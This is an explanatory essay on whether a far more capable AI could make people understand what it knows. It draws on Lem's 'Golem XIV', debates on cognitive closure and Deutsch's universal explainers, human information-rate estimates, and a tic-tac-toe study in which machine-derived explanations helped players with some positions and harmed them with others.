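# Can a far more capable AI make people understand, or only tell them what they are ready to take in?

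## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now know things that no person knows, or do things that no person can do, and it is unclear how much of this people could learn. One pessimistic answer is that a mind far more capable than ours could pass on only what its listeners were ready to take in. They would miss the rest, or get a version so simplified that little of the original was left.

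The claim is that a more capable mind, whatever it knows, can convey only what people are ready for. It rests on two premises about people. The first is that human thinking is slow, since a person can read, reason and remember only so much in an hour. The second is that social habit and superstition distort human thinking, because people take many of their beliefs from those around them and often keep them despite the evidence. The claim has no canonical author, and versions of it appear in fiction and in scientists' essays.

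People's slowness and prejudice are not enough to show that an AI can only tell them what they are ready to take in. A slow student who keeps going eventually understands, and prejudiced people sometimes change their minds. The claim also requires that people's readiness cannot change, or cannot change fast enough to matter, and people who make the claim rarely say which they mean.

### Two statements of the claim

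A machine makes the claim in "Golem XIV" (1981), a story in *Imaginary Magnitude* by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Golem is a military supercomputer that refuses to plan wars and lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead. It compares talking to people with giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan shrinks enough, but then it looks like a flea. People cannot reach Golem's level, and Golem cannot come all the way down to theirs, because "in descending I lose along the way what I wanted to convey". In a later lecture, Golem states the general rule that once the gap in intellect is large enough, the stronger party can no longer tell the weaker one anything about the matters that count most, and tends to fall silent because it knows how much simplification destroys. The rule also applies to Golem, since a still more powerful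 machine, Honest Annie, tells it no more than it could have guessed.

Both premises also appear in the story. Golem says that it exceeds people in mental capacity and "intellectual tempo", and that no person has the time or mental room to combine what separate specialists know. It adds that astrology persists among its listeners. Golem thinks a higher mind could give such an audience "only the fruits—not the knowledge itself". People would enjoy the results but become wards of the machine, like children who never grow up.

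A character's speech is not evidence, and Lem did not hold every opinion he gave Golem. In a remark on Lem.pl, the official site for his work, he says he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of man but rejects its view that human emotion is redundant. He does not mention the limits of communication there. The story is useful because it states the claim without softening it and shows a problem that follows from it. Golem admits that it could not fit its proofs into human language and so simply asserted its conclusions. Its audience has no way to tell whether it is bluffing, and some characters do take the lectures for a hoax by the institute's own programmers.

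The physicist Matthew Schwartz reaches a similar position in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). He writes that we should not be expected to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should then expect machines to be able to explain things to us. He thinks the wish for an explanation in human terms reflects a bias toward our own species, and he expects that wish to become harder and harder to satisfy.

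Schwartz argues partly from size. Within a few years, the largest language models grew from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 540 billion, roughly tenfold each year, while our ancestors' brains took ten million years to triple in size. The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and he expected language models to match that number within a few years and exceed it by the end of the decade. He grants that size is not everything. The comparison is also loose, since a parameter is not a synapse, and a difference in size does not show whether a more capable AI could make people understand a particular idea.

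Schwartz's example from particle physics is stronger. Physicists want to recognise top quarks, which are unstable, from the debris of their decay. The traditional method looks for features that theory picks out, such as signs of a W boson in the particle shower. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, with no theory built in, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a handful of quantities from the network that make sense to a physicist, but the network always performs better than those quantities alone, and Schwartz expects the gap to widen. He adds that physicists prize symmetries because they break a problem into blocks small enough to master. A machine may not need such blocks, and may use more powerful concepts that "may never be understandable to human beings".

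The example shows that a short list of readable quantities loses some of what the network can do, but it is weaker evidence about people. The network was built to classify particles, not to teach, so the loss could come from a limit in the audience or from the lack of a teacher. Human experts also have trouble explaining their skills. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, observed that the more complex a mental skill is, the more of it the expert knows intuitively and cannot put into words. If a good player cannot say why a move is good, that does not show that the pupil is unable to learn.

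Schwartz was answering Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argued in the same journal issue that a machine which understands something should be able to transfer that knowledge to a human. He likens this to a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you do not understand a scientific idea unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on an evolutionary timescale, so success in explaining an idea to a child is little evidence that a different kind of mind could explain one to a person. This is a fair objection to the saying, but his argument then depends on comparing a person to a cat. That comparison is doubtful, because a cat has no language, cannot ask what a word means and cannot take notes. Whether those differences remove the limit on what people can understand or only raise it is disputed, and the physicist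 David Deutsch denies that there is a limit.

### Capacity, preparation and willingness

Readiness here means what a person can take in at a given time. Its three components are capacity, preparation and willingness, and Lem's story contains an example of each.

Capacity is the speed of a human mind and its working memory, which is the amount of material a person can hold and manipulate at once. Teaching hardly changes it. The usual remedies for limited capacity are more time, smaller steps, or better packaging of the material. For example, when Golem sees its audience fidget, it infers that it has condensed too much and starts again more slowly. The blocks and notations that Schwartz describes are a form of packaging. They let physicists handle theories that would otherwise exceed their working memory, which suggests that people can understand more with a fixed capacity than it first appears.

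Preparation is the knowledge and concepts a person already has, and teaching can add to it. The narrator of Lem's afterword remarks that alchemists presented with quantum mechanics would have built neither bombs nor reactors. In the narrator's view, knowledge that comes too early is worthless because the student notices only that it clashes with what he already believes. But physics students now routinely learn quantum mechanics after several years of mathematics and physics, and nothing suggests that they have better brains than the alchemists did.

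Willingness is whether a person will attend to a message and accept it, given habits, loyalties and existing beliefs. In its last lecture, Golem told its listeners that it was saying farewell. The narrator, who had worked with the machine, writes of himself and his colleagues: "We failed to understand this, because we did not want to understand it." Understanding that a speaker is about to leave is within human capacity and requires no special training. In the same lecture, a listener who has written a book on Einstein twice interrupts Golem's account of higher minds to ask why it considers Einstein mistaken.

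All three failures look alike from outside because the listener never takes in the idea. But they need different remedies, and the original claim doesn't distinguish between them. Slowness is a matter of capacity, and social habit is mostly a matter of willingness. Superstition could be a failure of preparation or willingness, since one believer in astrology has never learned how far away the stars are, while another has learned it and does not care.

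### Three readings

On the weak reading, a person can take in only what they are ready for at that moment. This is nearly true by definition, since readiness was defined as what a person can take in. It applies to a schoolteacher as much as to a superintelligent machine. Much of the claim's appeal probably comes from people accepting the weak reading and then treating one of the bolder ones as established.

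According to the middle reading, a teacher can make people ready to understand more, but only at a human pace. People could learn any given thing the AI discovered, but they could not keep up with all of it. Suppose an AI produced one important result every day and a specialist needed a month to master each. She could learn any result she chose, but after a year she would have mastered only twelve of the 365. The middle reading would be weakened if a better teacher could make people learn many times faster than good human teaching does, and supported if improving the teacher stopped improving the pupil's learning.

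On the strong reading, some things a superior mind knows will stay beyond people however well it teaches them. Schwartz leans this way, though his "may never" is a conjecture. So does Golem when it offers fruits without knowledge. The strong reading does not require human learning to stop. Golem elsewhere tells its audience that they may "learn without limit, but only in a human way", and people could always have more to learn even if no course of study would ever teach them certain things.

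The dispute therefore concerns the middle and strong readings. If the middle reading is right, people have to choose what to learn and accept a growing backlog of things they haven't learned. If the strong reading is right, on some subjects they could never do more than take the AI's word.

### Belief, obedience, checking and understanding

A speaker who "gets through" to someone may have achieved any of several things. A doctor, for example, may find that a patient has high blood pressure and prescribe a diuretic, a tablet that lowers the pressure by making the kidneys shed salt and water. The patient believes the doctor if she accepts that her pressure is high and that this is dangerous. She obeys if she takes the tablet every morning, which she might do without believing the doctor, because her husband insists. She can also check what the doctor said by asking a second doctor to repeat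 the measurement, or by buying a cuff and watching the reading over the following weeks.

None of this requires her to know how the tablet works. Suppose she later catches a stomach bug and cannot keep water down. If she works out that a drug which removes water is now a hazard, and rings the surgery before taking the next tablet, she has understood the treatment. She has applied the reason for it to a case the doctor never mentioned.

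The claim is about understanding. An AI that designs a medicine which cures people has not refuted it, because people can take the medicine without understanding anything about it. Public disbelief in something an AI says does not confirm the claim either, because people can disbelieve what they understand. Checking that a statement is true is the easiest thing to mistake for understanding, because it feels like an intellectual achievement, but a person may have excellent grounds for being certain that a statement is true and still have no idea why it is true.

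### The test

The case of the doctor's patient suggests a general test of whether the person can now do something new, unaided, that they could not do before. The task has to be new so that they can't pass by repeating the lesson, and they have to do it unaided so that they can't read the answer off the machine. The test also needs a comparison to separate what the explanation adds from what people learn through practice.

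The test comes from *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), in which the British AI pioneer Donald Michie ranked learning programs by what they give to people as well as by how well they perform. A weak learner predicts more accurately as it gets more data. A strong learner also states its hypotheses in symbolic form that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner teaches the hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than someone who studied the same data alone. (These terms are unrelated to the weak and strong readings of the claim.) The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) classes most modern machine learning as weak, including AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go.

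Michie wanted machines at the top of this ranking. In their report of the same year, Michie and Hayes-Michie described software that would tutor human experts in domains "beyond unaided human grasp", and they chose chess endgames as the proving ground because these were easy to study and control. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. A test then showed that he had mastered part of it but could not master the whole. For a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions, they asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of the longest winning lines into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. A database could give the best move in any of these positions, so anyone could check a move in moments,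 but it did not contain an explanation of why the moves worked, and the grandmasters lacked one too.

Later researchers made the test exact. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives their definition of comprehensibility. Let *P* be a rule or program and *S* a group of people. *C*(*S*, *P*) is the average accuracy with which members of *S* classify new examples after studying *P* briefly, when they can no longer see it. The examples are drawn at random from the field that *P* covers. A companion measure, inspection time, is the average time they spend studying *P* before they apply it. Comprehensibility depends on the group, so a rule that is clear to logicians may confuse everyone else. Inspection time matters for the middle reading, which is about pace.

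To find what an explanation adds, one subtracts what people manage without it:

explanatory effect = (test score of people given the machine's explanation) − (test score of people who learned from examples alone)

If the first group gets 80 percent of new cases right and the second 60 percent, the effect is 20 percentage points. The effect can also be negative. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) found that explanations outside a "cognitive window" left people worse off than if they had learned alone.

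Machines have passed this test at least on a small scale. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Besold, Zeller and colleagues tested people on a relational concept, one defined by how things relate to each other. Participants could not learn it from a set of examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that a learning program had produced. Any argument that people could not understand something because they could not discover it overlooks the possibility that they could be taught it.

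A fluent explanation can still fail to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate study, compared three groups of people. One group taught themselves, one received explanations from a language-model system, and one received short explanations by experts. All trained on electrical circuits and then faced problems from two other fields with a related structure, which is a demanding version of "something new". The system's explanations were not enough to teach the strategy, and the study found a systematic gap between how well such explanations score on measures of quality and how much people learn from them. Because the study used 2025 systems, it is weak evidence about what a current model could teach, but it is a good reason to test what people learn instead of rating the explanation.

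A low score alone does not show its cause, but an experimenter can test possible explanations. More study time should help if the obstacle is speed, a preliminary course if it is preparation, and a messenger the audience trusts if it is willingness. If none of these helps, the strong reading gains some support but is not proved, because a better lesson may remain untried. A good score is more decisive because it refutes the strong reading for the material taught and the people who learned it, though it leaves open whether anyone else could learn it.

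## Whether human understanding has a fixed ceiling

No experiment can prove the strong reading, so people who hold it tend to argue from the nature of the human mind. Their opponents do the same, and the furthest of them, David Deutsch, thinks there is no ceiling.

### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

The simplest argument for a ceiling compares us with chimpanzees. The astrophysicist Martin Rees wrote that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and that some aspects of reality could likewise be beyond our brains. The science journalist John Horgan quotes him with approval in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a Scientific American review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A chimpanzee would learn no physics from a lifetime of lectures, and it has no idea that it is missing anything. If evolution left one primate in that position,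 it could have left us there too. But Rees claims only that this is possible, and the comparison doesn't show where our ceiling would be.

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between problems, which human minds can solve at least in principle, and mysteries, which systematically elude them. He hoped that studying our cognitive systems would show where the boundary lies, and he suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. The philosopher Colin McGinn takes this distinction as his starting point in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989).

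McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to any property or theory that it cannot grasp with its ways of forming concepts. A rat's mind may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to something that we can. A property is no less real because some minds are closed to it, just as ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it.

His example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains have experiences, because otherwise the link would be a miracle. He then considers two ways in which people might discover P:

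- **Looking inward.** Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Our concepts of experience are also limited to the kinds we have ourselves. A full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and to understand that theory we would need to grasp what the experience is like. McGinn thinks we can't.
- **Studying the brain.** Our senses present objects in space, and he argues that no spatial property could make the link to consciousness intelligible. Inference doesn't help either, because scientists introduce new concepts to explain what they observe, and purely physical observations never call for a concept that involves consciousness.

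McGinn thinks more intelligence would not solve this problem. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. So would an AI that was only a faster version of us, and it would therefore have no answer to convey. McGinn distinguishes *relative* closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from *absolute* closure, where no possible mind could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness. The strong reading requires relative closure, since it is about things that a superior mind does know.

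His argument is also more about discovery than teaching. He imagines someone handing us P "on a plate, as a gift from God" and thinks this would end the mystery, but he considers it impossible because we could not form the concept. An AI that had the concept might build it up in us by a route he did not consider. He grants that people already have mathematical concepts that seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and he speculates that a godlike mind might think about the brain in that way. If so, mathematics would be an obvious place for the AI to start teaching us.

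John Locke thought that our ideas of matter were so tied to perception that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn admires the reasoning but concedes that Locke now looks wrong about physics. That is also a reason for caution about claims that human understanding has a fixed ceiling.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object to a different step. They argue that McGinn's reasons show at most a psychological obstacle, and that people can represent a correct theory even if it never feels satisfying to them. I find quantum theory a good illustration here

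Physicists apply quantum mechanics to new cases every day, though they disagree about what it implies about reality. If the test of understanding is whether they can apply the theory to new cases, they understand a great deal of it, however strange they find it.

### Explanations that leave nothing out

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an advanced AI could not explain some of its decisions in a way that was both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

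He gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. It could list all hundred facts with their weights, but that would amount to giving the applicant a copy of the network, which would explain little. Or it could name only the one or two most important facts, which would be readable but inaccurate, since the others also contributed and could have changed the result.

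Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. He treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression, because a useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant. Counting shows that no method can losslessly shorten every message. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so the eight cannot each have their own shorter code. In general, there are 2^*N* strings of length *N* and only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones, so at least one string must go without a shorter code.

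The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that an AI's decisions are among the messages that resist shortening. A network that predicts well for new applicants must have learned regularities, and regularities make data compressible. How far its decisions compress depends on the network. The theorem also isn't about people. Yampolskiy himself says the difficulty would remain if the listener were another AI, so this part of his argument gives no reason to think human readiness is the obstacle.

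He also sets a higher standard than understanding normally requires. The patient who stops to ask about her diuretic when she has a stomach bug understands something about the drug, though she cannot describe what each cell in her kidneys is doing. If a loan officer studied the mortgage network and could then predict its decision for 95 of 100 new applicants, she would understand most of what it does, even though she got the other five wrong. Those five cases still matter, especially to the applicants, and Schwartz's top-quark network also leaves some cases unexplained.

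Yampolskiy also argues that people's ability limits which concepts they can understand. He infers that each concept requires a certain level of ability from the fact that universities demand higher test scores for harder subjects. He predicts a barrier at any concept that would need an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high, and he expects the real barrier to be lower because memory and attention are limited. But an IQ score ranks people against each other and does not measure the difficulty of ideas. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and there is no group of people from whom anyone could learn what such a score means.

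He compares us to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg. McGinn similarly suggests that we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. These comparisons don't support the strong reading well, because many children later learn biology and some learn relativity. Their maturing brains explain part of that progress, along with teaching, but a child's failure at five is still weak evidence of what the same person can ever understand.

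### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. He writes that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers", a line that appears in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*. In his view, anything that can be explained can be explained by people and to people. Horgan reports that Deutsch likens the belief that human understanding has a limit to the old habit of attributing natural events to the whims of gods. In both cases, people declare part of the world beyond explanation without saying why the limit falls there.

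The comparison with superstition is unfair to McGinn, who insists that the hidden property is natural and offers reasons why we in particular can't reach it. Deutsch has a better argument, which he set out for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. It starts from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to simple rules, and showed that one such machine can run the program of any other. Deutsch reasons as follows:

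1. The human brain is universal in Turing's sense, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
2. Technology can increase both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Special hardware makes no difference. Suppose, as Rees suspects, that aliens had a brain part adapted to concepts we lack. That part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, and an artificial device could compute the same signals for us.
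4. Humans and AIs therefore have the same range of possible understanding.

Much depends on the second step. Patel doubts that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily, and nobody has done it. The strong reading is also about what people can learn from teaching. If a person needs a new brain part before a lesson makes sense, teaching alone could not have made her understand it. Even if Deutsch is right that any idea could be understood by some extended version of a human being, an AI might still be unable to explain some of its ideas to anyone now alive.

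### Evolution and literacy

Horgan objects that natural selection designed us for reproduction, "not for understanding black holes or protein-folding". He thinks physics is already reaching our cognitive limits, because most physicists accept quantum mechanics for its predictions and few share Deutsch's view of what it means.

The evolutionary origin of an ability is a poor guide to its limits. We did not evolve to read, since writing is too recent to have shaped the human genome, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. People who learn to read reuse parts of the brain that evolved for vision, and most of the resulting changes in the brain appear even in those who learn as adults. Evolution makes a ceiling on understanding plausible, because nothing in our history guaranteed that we could understand everything, but we can't infer from it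 which ideas lie above that ceiling.

Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these adults could learn quantum computing if people are universal explainers.

Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can prevent learning, but thinks that a learning problem affecting a quarter of the population must lie in what he calls software, the ideas and habits a person has acquired. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, whereas his own relatives learned new languages quickly when they had to emigrate. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much of a scientific culture before quantum computing made sense.

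Deutsch attributes the failures to preparation and willingness, while Patel suspects capacity. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children could produce the correlation. That is possible, but he did not identify the feature, and if every failure can be blamed on not wanting to learn, no failure can count as evidence of a limit. The survey doesn't prove Patel's point either. It measured what adults could do on the day, and twin studies measure differences between people under the schooling they happened to get. Neither shows what the same people could learn from a patient teacher over several years.

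### Following every step without understanding

Even if Deutsch's first step is correct, and a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation, she might still be unable to understand some things an AI understands.

A clerk with a printout of a language model's parameters and instructions for using them could work out the model's output by hand, multiplying or adding two numbers at each step. Schwartz's largest example had 540 billion parameters, and producing one word takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, one word would take her about 17,000 years. If she lived that long, she would have a correct output but no idea why it was correct. To find out what would happen if the question changed slightly, she would have to start again.

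The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. One reply is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they do, an AI has made the clerk herself understand an idea only if she can use it without the paper.

On Deutsch's view, a person would understand if the right program became part of her own thinking, which is different from just following instructions. His argument therefore needs assumptions about memory, lifespan and concepts as well as the universality of computation. People lack the endless tape of Turing's machine. They can store information on paper, but they have only a small working memory for thought. Xie and Alanwar give the usual figure of about seven items, or "chunks", in immediate memory. Deutsch concedes that speed and lifespan rule out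 some computations, such as route-planning problems that would take longer than the age of the universe.

People get around both limits by using concepts. A chess master remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while a novice sees many separate pieces. Mathematicians do this on a much larger scale by naming a complicated object and then using the name to define the next object. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measures the effect in MathLib, a library of mathematics written for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. If one replaces every defined term with its definition until only primitive terms remain, the longest entry reaches about 10^104 terms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each further level of definitions roughly doubles the unfolded length, so ten levels multiply it by about a thousand, but the written length of entries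 stays roughly constant at every depth of the library.

So the length of a computation is a poor guide to whether people can understand the result. They can often understand something enormous if it breaks into parts that they can name and learn one at a time. Numerals work the same way. Writing a million takes a million strokes as a tally but only seven digits as a numeral.

This also suggests that a real ceiling might lie where ideas can't be compressed much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts the mathematics humans have developed with the much larger body of formally provable mathematics. Nested definitions often compress human mathematics exponentially, but the paper argues that formal mathematics in general can be compressed far less. Perhaps people have explored only the part that suits them. A mind with a much larger working memory might use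 ideas with hundreds of interacting parts and no helpful intermediate concepts, which people might be unable to follow.

That is more specific than the chimpanzee comparison, but still only a possibility. A statement that no one can compress may also have no illuminating explanation for anyone, in which case the AI would know that it was true but have no deeper reason to pass on. And failing to find a good set of concepts doesn't prove that none exists. For example, a million tally marks are too many to take in, but the same number is easy to read in digits.

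### Ten bits a second

Another part of the original claim is that people are slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits a second is like choosing one of about a thousand possible actions every second.

Their typing example shows the method. An expert types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The estimate leaves out how hard the typist hits each key because that doesn't affect the text. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they cannot predict.

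Slow fingers might explain this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where people mostly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so knowing which one it is in takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Their other estimates include these:

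| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

By comparison, the eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits a second, so people act on only a tiny fraction of what reaches them.

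The figure of 10 is rough. The rates in the table span a factor of ten, and the rate for reading, which is how many people would learn from an AI, is well above 10. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and learning from an explanation is mostly a conscious task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain.

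The estimate makes Deutsch's second step look harder. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve just as well. Jiang expects implants to bring real gains, especially for people with damaged nerves or muscles, but thinks the returns will diminish because a person still has to form and confirm each thought. Both arguments suggest that a faster connection would not be enough, though neither rules out a more radical change to the brain.

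A person who handles 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours handles 576,000 bits a day, or 72 kilobytes, which comes to about 26 megabytes a year. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

But few single ideas take anything near 26 megabytes to teach. At the rate in the typing example, that is about 42 million words, or 420 books of 100,000 words each. The limit matters much more to someone who hopes to keep up with everything an AI discovers, so the figure supports the middle reading better than the strong one.

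A bit rate also doesn't measure how much a message means to the person who receives it. As Jiang notes, a few words can call up a large structure of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. A mathematician who hears "The group is abelian" learns in a second or two that the order in which its elements are combined doesn't matter, along with many consequences, while someone who has never studied algebra learns almost nothing from the same words. The mathematician learns more because of earlier preparation, which may have taken years at the same slow rate.

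Speed could create a strict ceiling only if the shortest adequate explanation of an idea, including all the preparation, took longer than a human lifetime. Such ideas may exist, but none of the arguments here identifies one, so the strong reading remains unproved. Deutsch has not refuted it either, because his argument relies on enlarging the mind and the strong reading is about teaching it.

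## A simple game in which AI explanations helped, then harmed

Arguments about the limits of the human mind are hard to settle, partly because nobody can list what a superior mind might know. A small task in which researchers know every right answer is easier to study. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues chose noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They took the rules a program had learned for winning the game, turned them into explanations, and tested how well people played after studying them. The explanations helped with one kind of position, made no difference with another and did harm with a third.

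### The Island Game

Many adults already play noughts and crosses well, so an explanation can do little to improve their play. The researchers therefore disguised it as the Island Game, whose layout makes the resemblance hard to see. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources, drawn as symbols. Two players take turns claiming a territory. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island, or three territories with the same resource. The three islands and five resources match the eight winning lines of noughts and crosses, so any strategy that wins one game also wins the other.

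The program, called MIPlain, learned its rules by playing. It started with three concepts: a legal move, a won position and a *pair*. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty, so it is a threat to win on the next turn. In plain English, these are the rules it learned for the player who goes first:

- **Win in one move:** complete a line.
- **Win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
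- **Win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and after the block you must be in a position to use the two-move rule.

Suppose X holds the top-left corner of an ordinary noughts-and-crosses board and O holds the middle of the top row. X takes the bottom-left corner, which threatens the left column, and O blocks. X then takes the bottom-right corner, which threatens both the bottom row and a diagonal. O has no threat of its own and can block only one of X's, so X wins on the next move.

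Each participant first chose moves in 15 positions, five of each kind. They then trained on nine positions, picking one of two highlighted moves in each and learning which was right. One group had only this feedback. The other group also saw text and pictures based on MIPlain's rules, which the researchers had edited by hand. These showed why the right move worked and what could follow from the wrong one. Finally, everyone chose moves without help in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions, so they could not simply repeat an earlier answer.

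### The cognitive window

The measure of success was the explanatory effect, which here is the difference between the two groups' scores after training. An explanation counts as harmful if the effect is negative, meaning that people would have learned more without it, even if they were no worse off than before the lesson.

Michie used "human window" to mean the programs whose demands on memory and calculation suit a human mind. Ai and colleagues later tried to quantify this idea, proposing that an explanation helps only inside a cognitive window with two limits.

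The first limit is on the size of the rule. The theory treats a learner as someone who searches through possible rules for one that fits, and who can search only so many. The number of candidates is:

*B* = *m*ⁿ · *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

- *n* is the number of clauses in the rule. A clause is one statement of the form "this holds if those conditions hold".
- *m* is the number of templates that a clause can follow.
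- *p* is the number of concepts available to fill the slots in a template.
- *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause.

To build a clause, a learner picks one of *m* templates and fills up to 1 + *j* slots, one for the conclusion and the rest for the conditions. Each slot has *p* possible fillings, which gives *m* · *p*¹⁺ʲ possible clauses. A rule with *n* clauses involves *n* such choices, which gives (*m* · *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ possible rules.

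For the Island Game, the researchers used *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2. One clause then has 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities. Two clauses have 32² = 1,024, four have about a million, and seven have about 34 billion. When *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can grasp, the theory predicts that an explanation will do harm if the rule comes from a set of more than *B* candidates.

These totals are only a rough measure of difficulty. They count two concepts, a legal move and the number of pairs. Adding a third, a won position, raises *p* to 3 and gives four clauses about 136 million possibilities instead of one million. Either way, the count grows exponentially with the number of clauses, so a slightly longer rule can be much harder to find.

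The second limit is on how much work it takes to use the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols someone would handle while working through it. A nine-square board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Finding a legal move takes 34, made up of 12 for the question, 21 for the boards before and after the move, and 1 for the answer. They compare a rule's total with the total for solving the same problem using as few concepts as possible. If the rule's total is not lower, its explanation should bring no benefit.

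MIPlain's one-move rule fails this condition because it describes what a player would do anyway, which is to look for a move that completes a line. The two-move rule does save work, because a player who thinks in pairs can count the threats on the board instead of imagining each reply the opponent might make and checking that a win is still available after every one.

### What happened to the players

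The main results come from 58 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 29 in each group. The two groups performed similarly on two-move wins before training, and the group with explanations did better afterward (p = 0.028, meaning a difference at least this large would appear 2.8% of the time if the explanations had no effect). The groups also started out similar on three-move wins, but the group with explanations then got worse (p = 0.005).

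| Position | Clauses in the rule | Candidate rules | Cheaper than working it out? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | 32 | No | None detected |
| Win in two moves | 2 | 1,024 | Yes | Benefit |
| Win in three moves | 7 | About 34 billion | Yes | Harm |

The researchers think the three-move explanations did harm because people learned only part of the rule. For example, someone might remember to make one pair but forget to check where the forced block would leave them. They would then follow half a plan too confidently, when they might otherwise have looked at the board.

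The evidence for this pattern is thin. Ninety people took part online, but the analysis included only the 58 whose first scores lay within one standard deviation of the average. The researchers wanted to exclude people who already played well or who struggled with the interface, so the results apply only to people who started near the average. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, shrank to nine after several dropped out and the same filter removed others. Two of the nine had studied alone and seven had received explanations, too few to support a conclusion.

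Three earlier trials had used ordinary noughts and crosses, with London undergraduates, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. None found a consistent effect. The researchers suggest that the adults knew the game too well to improve and that the pupils were given too much information to take in. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

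The harm is also better supported than the benefit. Because the researchers tested three kinds of position, they were more likely to find a difference by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the three-move result meets that threshold. The benefit gets some support from the earlier experiment in which people applied a relational concept correctly after reading a program's definition.

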